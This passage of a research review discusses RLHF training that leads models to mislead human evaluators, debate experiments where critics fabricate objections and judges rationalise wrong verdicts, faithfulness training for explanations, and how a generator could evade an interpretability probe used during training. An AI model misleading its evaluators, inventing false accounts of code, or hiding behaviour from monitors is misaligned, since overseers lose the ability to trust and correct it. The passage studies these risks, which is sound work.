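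Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code for the training experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They attribute much of the result to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about the evaluators, who accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were fluent and consistent. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

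Wen and colleagues found that training the model on actual correctness made it mislead people far less often. CriticGPT's training used a similar safeguard, since its raters had a description of a real bug. Critics trained without such data did much worse in the CriticGPT researchers' automated tests. But the safeguard covers only the known bug. A rater may still give credit for a persuasive but false claim about another line of code, or about why the generator wrote the code.

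### Fabricated objections and rationalised verdicts

Critics can invent objections without any training in persuasion. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prompted a strong model to solve a problem and argue for its solution. The same model also played a critic, which agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, so the researchers could check every verdict.

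The researchers compared debates with a format in which the solver argued for its solution unopposed. They measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. The main result is that adding a critic raised this score by 14.0 to 15.7 points for three of five pairs of models, although one of these gains shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement produced no measurable improvement.

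For the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A critique can also replace a reader's own checking. The judges checked less when a critic was present, and among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share that involved real checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one.

Critics rejected correct solutions in 0.8 to 1.7% of the ARC debates and in 3.0 to 10.7% of the programming debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible than a false rule about a grid. In one case, the critic traced a correct program step by step but skipped a line that reduced a counter, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the solver pointed out the omission, the critic repeated its trace.

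Judges also produced false details. One program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic correctly reported that the program failed for 0 but gave its output as 0. The judge responded with a table in which the program had a special rule for this input and printed 1. The program had no such rule, yet the judge gave its verdict with 99% confidence. A critique can therefore be right that a program has an error and still contain a false explanation of what the program does.

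When judges rejected a correct solution, their explanations contained a rationalisation, meaning a plausible argument constructed for the wrong verdict, in 67 to 100% of the reviewed cases. When they accepted a wrong solution, they had usually done too little work. On ARC, they typically adopted the solver's rule and checked the solution against it. Claude Opus alone assigned these labels and no person checked a sample, so the large differences between judges are more reliable than the exact rates. The labels also describe only the text of the explanations, not what produced the verdict.

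Elasky and colleagues recommend training critics to offer checks that could prove them wrong, such as an input on which the program fails. This would make fabricated objections easier to catch, but it would work less well for claims about the cause of a failure. Running the program on the input 0 can show that it fails there, but testing the claim that the generator forgot about 0 requires repeated questioning that can distinguish between possible causes.

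### Training for faithfulness itself

Some methods aim to make explanations faithful, but so far only a model's explanations of its own decisions. In Wang and Atanasova's method, SR-NLE, models revise their explanations using a list of important input words. The revised explanations scored better on faithfulness, but the method left the model's weights unchanged, so the model would have to repeat the process for its next explanation.

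Doi and colleagues instead trained models to give better explanations at the first attempt. They found the most influential word in each text with the word-removal method from their test, wrote explanations that named it, and trained the model on them. They call these explanations pseudo-faithful because the method only estimates each word's influence. Training improved measured faithfulness on all three of their classification tasks. A model trained on one style of explanation also improved on the other two, and trained models showed signs of improvement on new tasks and in explanations that named several words.

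The transfer between styles is encouraging, because a model that had only memorised a form of words would not show it. But the transfer may have a less interesting cause. In film reviews, emotional words such as "dreadful" and "superb" usually matter most to the verdict. A model could learn to name the most emotional word, which would help in every style, without learning anything about its own processing. One way to check would be to train a different model on the same explanations. If that model named the influential words equally well, the explanations would not require self-knowledge, though they could still be accurate.

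SR-NLE's measure is easier to satisfy by accident, because an explanation passes if it mentions the word that the researchers inserted into the question. Suppose a question has 20 words that an explanation might mention. An explanation that mentions 5 of them at random will miss the inserted word 75% of the time, and one that mentions 10 will miss it 50% of the time. The measured rate of unfaithfulness would fall by 25 percentage points, even though the words are random in both cases. SR-NLE's word lists contain information about the model, so chance probably doesn't account for its whole gain, but a fair test would compare them with random lists of the same length.

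A measure becomes less informative once developers train models to score well on it. Developers can guard against this by training with one measure and testing with another. For example, they could train a model to name the words that influenced its answer, then test whether its explanations help an observer predict its answers to altered questions.

If these methods worked perfectly on a critic, its critiques would state its real reasons for objecting. A critique might then say that the critic rejected 2/5 only because the reference answer was 5/6. This would be an improvement, but it would not show why the generator answered 2/5 or what the generator would learn from the correction. Training the generator to explain itself comes closer to showing this, since Guo and colleagues found that such explanations can track small changes in behaviour.

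### Using interpretability to choose what a model learns

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding how AI models work internally, has proposed using such tools during training to shape what a model learns from each example. Developers would try to identify the different things a model could learn from an example and keep only the ones they want, rather than finding out after training what it had learned.

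A worked solution to 1/2 + 1/3 could teach a generator to convert fractions to a common denominator or to copy each denominator into the other fraction's numerator. If a tool could separate the parts of the weight update that correspond to these two lessons, developers could strengthen the first and remove the second. If the tool had identified the parts correctly, the description of the learned change would be accurate, because developers would have used it to make the change.

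The main objection is that training against a tool can ruin it. Suppose a probe detects the shortcut in the generator's activations, and training penalises the generator whenever the probe responds. The generator can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by keeping it but representing it in a way the probe no longer detects. The probe would stop responding in both cases, so the developers could no longer rely on it to inspect the finished model.

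Supporters of the approach reply that the danger depends on how developers use the tool. One precaution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the generator's answers. Training can then change the activations the probe measures only by changing the text, so the generator can't hide a behaviour merely by representing it differently. Developers can also use other tools only for inspection, not for training, or train a new probe afterwards to check whether the behaviour remains.

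These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers contain an unwanted behaviour, and the frozen probe flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Training would then reward the unflagged answers, 50 bad and 475 good. If the 50 have something in common, the generator can learn to produce more like them. Li and colleagues similarly say that keeping EnGRICH's checking model fixed does not by itself rule out exploitation of the reward.

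The probe also has to work on the behaviour that training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had scored 99.3% at detecting deliberately planted flaws in another model's code, where guessing would score 50%. On the wrong programs from their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. Freezing a copy would not have helped, because the probe detected the wrong kind of flaw from the start.

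If the generator writes only "5/6", a probe on the frozen copy cannot tell whether the generator used the general rule or the fraction shortcut, because the copy reads the same text either way. Running the probe on a frozen copy suits behaviour that shows in the text, such as invented facts. To distinguish methods that give the same answer, developers would have to read the generator's own activations, but training can then teach the generator to evade the probe.
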